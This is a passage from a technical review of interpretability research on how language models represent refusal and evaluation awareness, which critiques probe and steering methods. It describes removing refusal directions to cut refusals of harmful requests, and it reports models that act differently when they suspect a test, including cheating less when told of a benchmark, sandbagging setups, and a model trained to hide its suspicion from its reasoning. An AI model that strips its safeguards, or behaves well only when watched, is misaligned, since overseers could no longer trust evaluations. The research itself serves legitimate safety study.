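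In the earlier two-axis example, logistic regression put nine times as much weight on the axis with less scatter. After an analyst removes the probe's learned direction, the class averages are still 0.88 apart, and another probe can beat chance. In thousands of dimensions, the analyst can repeat these steps for many rounds.

Nearly 100 rounds therefore show that the difference between the two kinds of argument is spread over many dimensions, not that the model has that many concepts of deception. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that their data capture true deception, because the models argued for wrong answers only when asked to.

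## Refusal

A chat model refuses when it declines to do what the user asks. Refusal is easier to label than deception because it usually shows in the reply, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Even so, researchers have described the model's representation of refusal as one direction, as a cone, and as eleven directions, partly because they searched for different shapes.

### One direction

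In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then computed the difference between its mean activations on the two sets. Each combination of layer and formatting token after the user's instruction gave one candidate vector. They picked the vector that best controlled refusal on 32 other instructions of each kind while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

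Adding the chosen vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction reduced refusals of harmful requests. Both interventions worked as predicted across 13 models, which is strong evidence about what controls refusal.

The difference-in-means result is weaker evidence about how models represent refusal. The procedure returns one vector per model regardless of the geometry, so it could not have revealed a second direction. The two sets of instructions also differ in harmfulness, not only in whether the model refuses them, and the difference in means reflects both.

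The single direction may partly reflect how developers write refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the low dimension of a small OLMo 2 model's refusal activations to training examples that repeatedly open with the same words. More varied openings raised the effective number of dimensions.

### Where zero refusal lies

Ablating a refusal direction assumes that a component of zero means "no refusal". Suppose that, along a refusal direction of length 1, activations average 3 for requests the model answers and 7 for requests it refuses. Setting the component to 0 moves an activation 3 units past the average for answered requests, perhaps into a region where natural activations rarely fall.

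Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, therefore measure refusal from a reference point:

α = r·(h − v₀) / ‖r‖²

Here r is the difference in means, and v₀ is the average activation for examples without refusal. The value of α is 0 at that average and 1 at the average for refusals. In the example, r has length 4, so an activation at 5 has an α of 0.5.

They tested this on ten models. Adding a fixed multiple of r affects prompts differently because their activations start in different places. Setting α itself to a fixed value brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts much closer together, but did not make them equal. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, ordinary ablation produced gibberish, while ablation measured from v₀ produced coherent text.

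The correction matters for interventions but not for linear probes. A probe's constant b already moves the zero point, and AUROC does not depend on where that point is. Two analysts could therefore agree on the direction and every probe score but still get different results when they "remove" refusal.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not start from averages. They trained vectors directly for their effect on refusal, with a penalty for disturbing the model's answers to harmless requests. They also looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone of N dimensions contains every vector

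r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all zero

where the edges b₁ to b_N have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In two dimensions this is a quarter of a plane, and in three it is the space inside the corner of a box. The λs cannot be negative because moving backwards along an edge should make refusal less likely.

To find a cone, they chose its number of dimensions, N, then started with N random perpendicular vectors and adjusted them until both the edges and random directions between them had the desired effect. They then tested 256 directions from inside each finished cone. They report cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions became weaker as N grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions stopped helping after four.

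This search restores the right angles after every step, so it can only return a cone with perpendicular edges. If the effective directions formed a narrower cone, a curved surface or a few separate lines, the search would still return a right-angled cone, and some directions in it would affect refusal only weakly. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that regions they did not find may also affect refusal.

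A cone can also appear in a model that has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose refusal depends only on an activation's projection onto one direction, c. Four perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with c, and every direction in the cone between them then has a similarity of at least 0.5. Adding any of these directions would make refusal more likely, so an analyst who tested only addition would find a four-dimensional cone.

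Ablation is a stricter test than addition because, if an activation lies along c, removing one edge of that cone reduces its projection onto c by only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Wollschläger and colleagues tested both addition and ablation, so a single direction is a less likely explanation of their cones. A single direction could still explain them if refusal has a sharp threshold that a modest drop in the projection can cross.

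### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If r and v are perpendicular and v has length 1, removing v from an activation leaves its projection onto r unchanged:

r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h

That holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the first coordinate's value to the second, so that (2, 0) becomes (2, 2). The second coordinate then depends on the first, even though their axes are perpendicular. If someone sets the first coordinate to zero beforehand, the neuron adds nothing and the second coordinate stays at zero too.

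Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B perpendicular to the difference in means, then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition than perpendicularity, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

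They added a penalty for violations and found several directions that roughly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect. They conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. Changing only the input text could also weaken the model's expression of one of these directions, so that direction is not purely a product of the intervention.

Calling r and v "independent mechanisms" is still a strong interpretation, because the condition concerns only how strongly activations point along each direction. Both directions could meet it and still feed into one later component that determines whether the model refuses and writes the result along a third direction. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

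### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern what the model is or can do, such as questions that assume it has a body. Two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

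The direction for each kind of refusal was the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Similarities ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Fresh samples of the same kind gave directions with similarities of about 0.95 to 0.99, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between kinds.

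But a similarity near 0.5 is hard to interpret, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. If three unrelated groups of prompts have average activations that are equally far apart, those averages form an equilateral triangle. The lines from one corner to the other two meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is exactly 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore produce the typical value. The 0.92 is much better evidence of something shared.

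*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own comparison prompts. It uses 213 sets of four closely matched requests. Each set has one request for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of an invented person, one for something unsafe or private, and a nearly identical version of each that the model should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

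Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This adds no evidence beyond the similarity s between the two directions, because it equals √((1 + s)/2), which is 0.71 even when they are perpendicular.

The transfer test is more informative. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but a probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so part of that gap may come from a shift in the scores rather than a worse direction.

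*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) found two directions about 75 degrees apart in Gemma 2 9B. One separates harmful requests from neutral questions, and the other separates questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", from the same neutral questions.

| Study | Kinds of refusal | Comparison prompts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
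| Joad and colleagues | 11 kinds | Same pool for ten of them | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Son and colleagues | Lack of knowledge, safety | Separate and closely matched | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Harmful content, self-reference | Same neutral questions | 0.25 |

The 75-degree angle is a rough estimate. Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to only ten prompts per category, which they acknowledge is too few to determine a direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions. They used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. For harmful content, its direction was 47 degrees from the difference in means (a cosine similarity of 0.68), so changing the method can turn a direction by more than half the angle they report between categories. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) traces a similar disagreement between methods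 to the covariance of the classes, which also affects comparisons of truth probes.

### The same effect at full strength

The 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B are very different, but steering along each of them raised refusals to similarly high levels. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal and half of which were harmless. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the steering strength reported in their main results, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% on the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93% on the harmless ones.

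Much of this agreement is a ceiling effect, since directions that make the model refuse nearly everything are bound to look alike. At just under a third of that strength, the model refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the results become nearly identical only at high strength. The agreement also had an exception in Qwen-7B, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at 50%.

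The directions changed how the model refused. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for unsupported requests, all the refusals they classified cited the model's own limitations. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it was "just a text-based AI" without a body. When they steered it along the direction for general safety refusals, all the classified refusals cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B.

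Subject matter might explain some of this, since requests for hate speech and requests for transcription are about different things. Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the subject but draw a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. One rewrite raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others moved only 4 to 7 of 50 refusals towards the intended reason, and two had no such effect.

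Khindkar and Povarova measured the wording more directly. They added the difference in means for harmful content to prompts about the model itself, which the model already refused. Safety vocabulary, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. The opposite intervention raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75.

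### Shared and specific units

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to try to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 units by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They compared the top 1,000 units for each kind. At the three layers they examined in Gemma, any two lists shared between 731 and 977 units.

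They conclude that refusal has a core of shared units and a tail of specific ones, including some that respond to requests for harassment and others that respond to requests to transcribe audio. On this account, each refusal direction combines mostly the same units in different proportions.

The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that 878 to 893 units appear on all 11 lists, but at every layer some pair of lists shares fewer than 800, so the reported range cannot be right. Only about 90 units are active on a typical token, so many of the lower entries on a list of 1,000 may barely distinguish refusals. Using the same harmless prompts for most kinds of refusal would also increase the overlap. Since an autoencoder can split one curved feature among many units, a unit specific to one kind of refusal need not be a separate feature.

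### What controls refusal and what the model represents

"One direction" and "many dimensions" are partly answers to different questions. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever its activation's projection onto c passes a threshold. Adding a vector of length α at an angle θ to c raises that projection by α cos θ. A direction whose cosine with c is 0.5 needs twice the strength of c to raise it by the same amount, but with enough strength both produce refusal every time. The rest of the added vector is perpendicular to c and can encode the reason for refusing, which affects the wording.

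This simple model fits the steering results fairly well. All but one of the directions could push refusal close to its ceiling, and in Gemma the directions for safety and content did so at lower strengths than those for incomplete or unsupported requests. A language model could therefore have a single control for refusal and still represent in detail why it refuses. Steering is a poor way to discover that detail if the analyst records only whether the model refused.

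Ablation shows that the single control does not account for all refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma still refused 34–45% of the requests in the four non-safety categories concerning capabilities or missing information. In the other seven categories, at most 15% of refusals remained. Llama and Qwen refused 11–49% of the same non-safety requests after ablation, but the researchers had chosen those requests because Gemma refuses them, so the three models may have had different refusal rates before ablation.

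The safety direction thus seems sufficient to make a model refuse almost any request, but not necessary for every refusal. Arditi and colleagues established their result on harmful requests, so it may not apply when a model declines because a question makes no sense. Finding 11 directions also does not show that each one is a separate control over refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse one it represents as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. It compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

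At the last token of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful requests that it answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to those for other requests that it answered. Activations for harmless requests that the model refused were closer to those for other harmless requests at the earlier token, and to those for other refused requests at the later one. Even with the same training labels, a probe would therefore tend to detect harmfulness at the earlier token and refusal at the later one. Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

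Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test where their effects would differ. After each instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

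This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgement of harm, because "No" is also a word used to refuse. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, where the request is to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably promotes words such as "No" whatever the question, rather than making the model deny that a bomb could cause harm. In the comments on the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not declining to answer. The author conceded that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the direction may just elicit refusal tokens.

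The result depends on the layer as well as the token. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, while the direction for Bashkir was almost perpendicular to it, with a similarity of −0.01. But the comparison used layer 30, which suited English, and the refusal signal for Bashkir peaked around layers 35 to 40. An analyst who checked only layer 30 might have concluded that the model represents refusal in unrelated ways in English and Bashkir.

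Another way to separate refusal from harmfulness is to hold harmfulness fixed, as Joad and colleagues did in an appendix. The usual refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, so both properties change at once. When they compared refused and answered prompts that were all harmless, the resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one. When all the prompts were harmful, the similarity was 0.47.

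The usual direction therefore seems to contain much besides refusal. With harmfulness held fixed, the refusal directions from harmless and harmful prompts had a similarity of only 0.28, so there may be no single refusal direction once harmfulness is removed. But refusals of harmless prompts are scarce, and their direction is unstable, with estimates from two datasets having a similarity of just 0.15.

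## Situational awareness and the sense of being tested

Unlike a refusal, a model's recognition of a test may not show in its replies. This recognition is part of situational awareness, a model's ability to use the facts that it is a language model and that it is currently in testing or in deployment. Evaluation awareness, the part that researchers probe most, is a model's representation of being tested as opposed to deployed. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety evaluations will make it look safer than it is.

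### Ways to recognise a test

Most probes for evaluation awareness assume a single direction, with tests at one end and deployment at the other. This is a strong assumption, because a prompt can resemble a test in several ways. It might have a multiple-choice format, cover a typical exam topic, mention an evaluator or describe an implausible situation. A model may also only slightly suspect that it is being tested. These cases may not all move activations in the same direction.

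In its written reasoning, a model can show at least two kinds of recognition that don't always occur together: that it faces a test question, and that someone intends to evaluate it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, examined what Qwen3.5-27B wrote before answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model remarked that it faced a test question in 34.5% of cases and never remarked on an intention to evaluate it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it remarked on a test question in 0.5% of cases and on an intention to evaluate it in 14.0%.

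A simple example shows how a probe could miss one kind entirely. Suppose an activation is

h = f a + s b

where f measures how test-like the format is, and s is 1 if the prompt states that an evaluation is under way and 0 otherwise. Researchers often build matched pairs that contain the same task and differ only in that statement. The format cancels, so the difference in means is b. Ordinary benchmark questions don't mention an evaluation, so for them s is 0 and the probe's score is

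b·h = f (a·b)

If a and b are perpendicular, benchmark questions and users' requests all score 0. If they point partly away from each other, benchmark questions score lower than users' requests, and AUROC falls below 0.5. In both cases the model could still recognise the questions by their format. Matching the pairs removes confounds, but also removes cues that the model may use. As with truth probes and negation, training on both kinds of cue could fix the probe's failure without changing its shape.

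### The first probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed Llama-3.3-70B. They trained their preferred probe on pairs of prompts. A typical prompt asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and offers the answers (A) Yes and (B) No. They filled in "A" for one prompt in each pair and "B" for the other, then took the difference between the average activations at the answer. The resulting direction therefore contrasts saying yes with saying no, in prompts that all look like tests.

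Nguyen and colleagues trained one probe for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, 480 in total. To score a prompt, they averaged the projections of its tokens onto the probe. They tested the probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, an existing benchmark, half labeled "testing" and half "deployment". For each training set they kept the layer with the highest AUROC, and the six selected probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. Selecting the layers on the same prompts used to report these scores inflates them by an unknown amount.

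The preferred probe scored 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random probes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. But the random probes used only layer 23, while the trained probe was selected from 80 layers. A random vector is also about as likely as its opposite, so random probes average close to 0.5 even if each one separates the classes fairly well.

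Length and special characters are also weak baselines. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier using only how often each word appears separates the same 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choices", while the deployment prompts are real requests, with words such as "write". Comparing the two scores directly is unfair because the word classifier learned from the labels and the probe did not, but the result does mean that any direction related to format could score well.

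Nguyen and colleagues then applied their probe to existing tests of deception. It classified every prompt in a set about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of prompts in a set about sandbagging and 37% in a set with shorter, more realistic descriptions. They take this as a sign that models may recognise such evaluations. The probe could again be responding to format, since they noticed that test-like prompts tended to have more structure and that the probe also flagged maths problems from real users.

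Steering gave little support for the probe. When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, so the model did respond to information about its situation.

### Larger models and earlier layers

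*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the yes-or-no recipe to 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was scored by |AUROC − 0.5| at its best layer. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report that this score rises with model size as a power law, and they say this will help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

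The score cannot exceed 0.5, so it cannot keep rising as a power law. Because the score uses an absolute value, a probe that ranks prompts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, scores the same as one with an AUROC of 0.7. Separating two kinds of prompt is also very different from deceiving anyone. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, out of the main analysis because of possible contamination with benchmark data.

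*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same method with more model sizes per family. In the table, depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The last column gives the model's accuracy when asked directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth | Accuracy when asked |
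|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
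| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

AUROC does not rise steadily with model size in any of the three families. Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late to early as Qwen and Gemma models grow, although the smallest Qwen model is an exception. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, making it available in earlier layers.

An early peak could also mean that the probe is detecting vocabulary. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer, and Manek takes activations before the layer's attention block. If the numbering is as Manek describes it, no information has moved between tokens by then, so each activation depends only on its own token. The probe's direction would then reflect only the difference between the letters A and B. The probe could still reach 0.754 because the two sets of test prompts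 use such different words. Chaudhary and colleagues likewise found that layer 2 was the best layer in the 32B Qwen model.

### Changing the wording of the prompts

Both studies of size took their directions from the same 203 question pairs. Noël tested how much this choice matters by writing six prompt framings for evaluation and six for deployment, then putting identical tasks inside each. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 directions per model.

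On four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score was positive for 21 of the 36 directions and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. Changing only the deployment wording moved it from −0.82 to 0.94. Correlations across only four models are unstable, but the slopes largely replicated on separate halves of the test prompts, so they reflect the wording more than noise in the prompts. In two other model families, the correlation was positive for most wordings and negative for the rest.

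The directions depended on the wording. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings averaged 0.37. That average includes some pairs that shared one framing. Directions from pairs that shared no framing should average about 0.27, judging by the shares of variance that Noël reports. The directions therefore have a common component, but it makes up only about a quarter of a typical direction's squared length.

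A larger set of test prompts does not solve the problem. Noël estimates how reliably a study can rank models with

reliability = M / (M + W/k + P/n + E/kn)

where k is the number of wordings and n the number of blocks of test prompts. M is the variance between models, W is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, P is the same for test prompts, and E is the remainder. With one wording and one block, reliability is 0.018, where researchers conventionally want 0.80. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. These figures come from just four models, and in the other families reliability ranged up to 0.263, so they are rough.

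Noël also ran a stricter control than random vectors. It keeps the question pairs but reverses each pair's difference on the toss of a coin:

v = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in pair i, and n is the number of pairs. These directions carry no consistent information about evaluation, and they too could be taken from their best layer. On the four smaller Qwen models, they reached 70–116% of Manek's published scores, with scores measured as distance from 0.5. For the 7B model, the published 0.190 was below the average for meaningless directions under both prompt formats in Manek's code.

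This reanalysis casts doubt on the claim about depth. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst, because many layers score almost equally well. The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues holds up better, since correcting for the advantage of choosing the best layer only lowered the correlation between size and score from 0.60 to 0.56. But Noël could not run the coin-toss control on those 15 models, and the correlation still comes from one set of question pairs.

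### The last token or the average

Where an analyst reads the activations can change the conclusion as much as the wording can. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions for six open models from 16 matched pairs, with one member of each pair indicating a real user and the other an evaluator. They read activations at the last token and tested the directions on real users' prompts and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

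All six models had an AUROC above 0.7 at their best layer. In Nemotron3-49B, however, AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance everywhere else.

Heidari and colleagues therefore also averaged the probe's score over all the prompt's tokens. The middle layers of Nemotron now separated the two sets, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, meaning that MASK prompts looked more like deployment than real users' prompts did. The separation ran the opposite way on the maths and trivia benchmarks used to set the cut-off.

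They say the separation is real but its sign depends on the benchmark. A direction for the sense of being tested should not change sign between benchmarks, so averaging seems to have picked up something else about the text, perhaps its topic or style. Under the scoring rule of Chaudhary and colleagues, this result would have counted as evaluation awareness of 0.2.

The probes also failed to predict which replies mention a test. Across the MASK prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and a language-model judge's rating of the reply stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for most models random directions did just as well. The ratings are also uncertain. For the Olmo 3 models with chat training, the main judge found signs of awareness in 3–6% of replies, while a second judge with looser instructions found them in 57–67%, mostly because it counted remarks about role-play and instructions.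 Steering along the probe's direction still increased awareness ratings in several models, so the direction can affect what a model says about tests.

### A model that marks its own suspicion

All these studies lack a reliable label for whether a model recognised a prompt as a test. The prompt's source does not show this, and asking the model changes the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study.

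Qwen3.5-27B was first trained on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. A second round of training discouraged the model from mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. A system prompt then told the model it belonged to that family. It added § to 99.7% of its MMLU answers, while remarks about test questions in its reasoning fell from 34.5% to 17.0%.

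Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the MMLU figure to 0.1%, which is good evidence that the sign is tied to the concept of evaluation. Telling it that it was in deployment hardly changed the figure (98.3%). For this model, "deployed" is apparently not the opposite of "tested", which is a problem for any direction defined by contrasting the two. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be tested.

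They then checked whether activations from before the answer could predict the sign. They built every method on the original model, so none had information about what the sign means. Four of their ten linear probes were differences in means between prompts that openly describe an evaluation and prompts that don't. They trained the other six on the original model's reasoning, using a judge's labels for remarks about tests.

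The table gives AUROC just before the model starts reasoning. The first column uses 16 contrastive pairs from the earlier study where Heidari and colleagues got theirs. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to say. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Prompts | Contrastive pairs | Best trained probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
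|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The four contrastive directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four did worse than chance on WildChat. The 0.931 on BBH can be explained by the prompt's first word, "Answer" or "Make", which predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best trained probe had a median of 0.661, which falls midway between two good results and two near chance. That probe was the best of ten, at the best of several positions.

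The contrastive directions fail much as the probe in the two-direction example does. They come from explicit statements about evaluation, while the model mostly uses the sign when the format suggests a test. Its use of the sign was correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (0.42) but not with remarks about an intention to evaluate (−0.09). Yet steering along the direction from the 16 pairs raised the share of marked HarmBench answers from 5.0% to 40.8%. So a direction can make a model treat a prompt as a test even if the model normally recognises tests along a different one.

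The failure to predict the sign has other possible causes. Donnelly and colleagues built the probes on the original model, and further training may have changed its representations. The model may also recognise some tests only while it reasons, after the position where the probes did best. No probe was trained on the sign itself, so the result shows that existing probes transfer badly, but not that the information is missing or hard to read linearly.

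### Curved shapes remain untested

Almost no one seems to have published tests of non-linear or multidimensional probes for evaluation awareness. None of the studies above trained a quadratic probe, a subspace probe or a small neural network on this concept. Manek lists non-linear probes as future work, as do Heidari and colleagues.

The activation oracle comes closest, since a language model can compute very complicated functions of an activation. Its median was lower than the best linear probe's. But nobody trained it on labelled examples of evaluation awareness, so its result is weak evidence about the concept's shape. The sign would allow a direct comparison. An analyst could train linear and low-rank quadratic probes on some kinds of prompt and test them on others, which would also show whether combining several cues helps.

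### Suspicion in recent models

Frontier models raise the possibility that they are being tested far more often than the open models that researchers have probed. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, the main judge found any sign of awareness in at most 6.1% of a model's replies. The models, prompts and criteria all differ, so the gap does not measure a trend.

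Models can also voice suspicion less often while recognizing more evaluations, which is when a working probe would be most useful. Donnelly and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by the institute, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards but mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3% of cases. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%.

Anthropic has used internal evidence for this purpose, though it did not rely on a single direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scored them. The judge decided that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

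One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result tentative. As in the contrastive pairs, the models were told about the test and did not have to infer it.

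If a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests, we learn more by measuring how often it also suspects this during real use. A probe trained to separate benchmark prompts from users' prompts is poorly suited to measuring that rate, because its labels match the model's suspicions only if the model recognises every benchmark prompt as a test and never suspects that a user's prompt is one.
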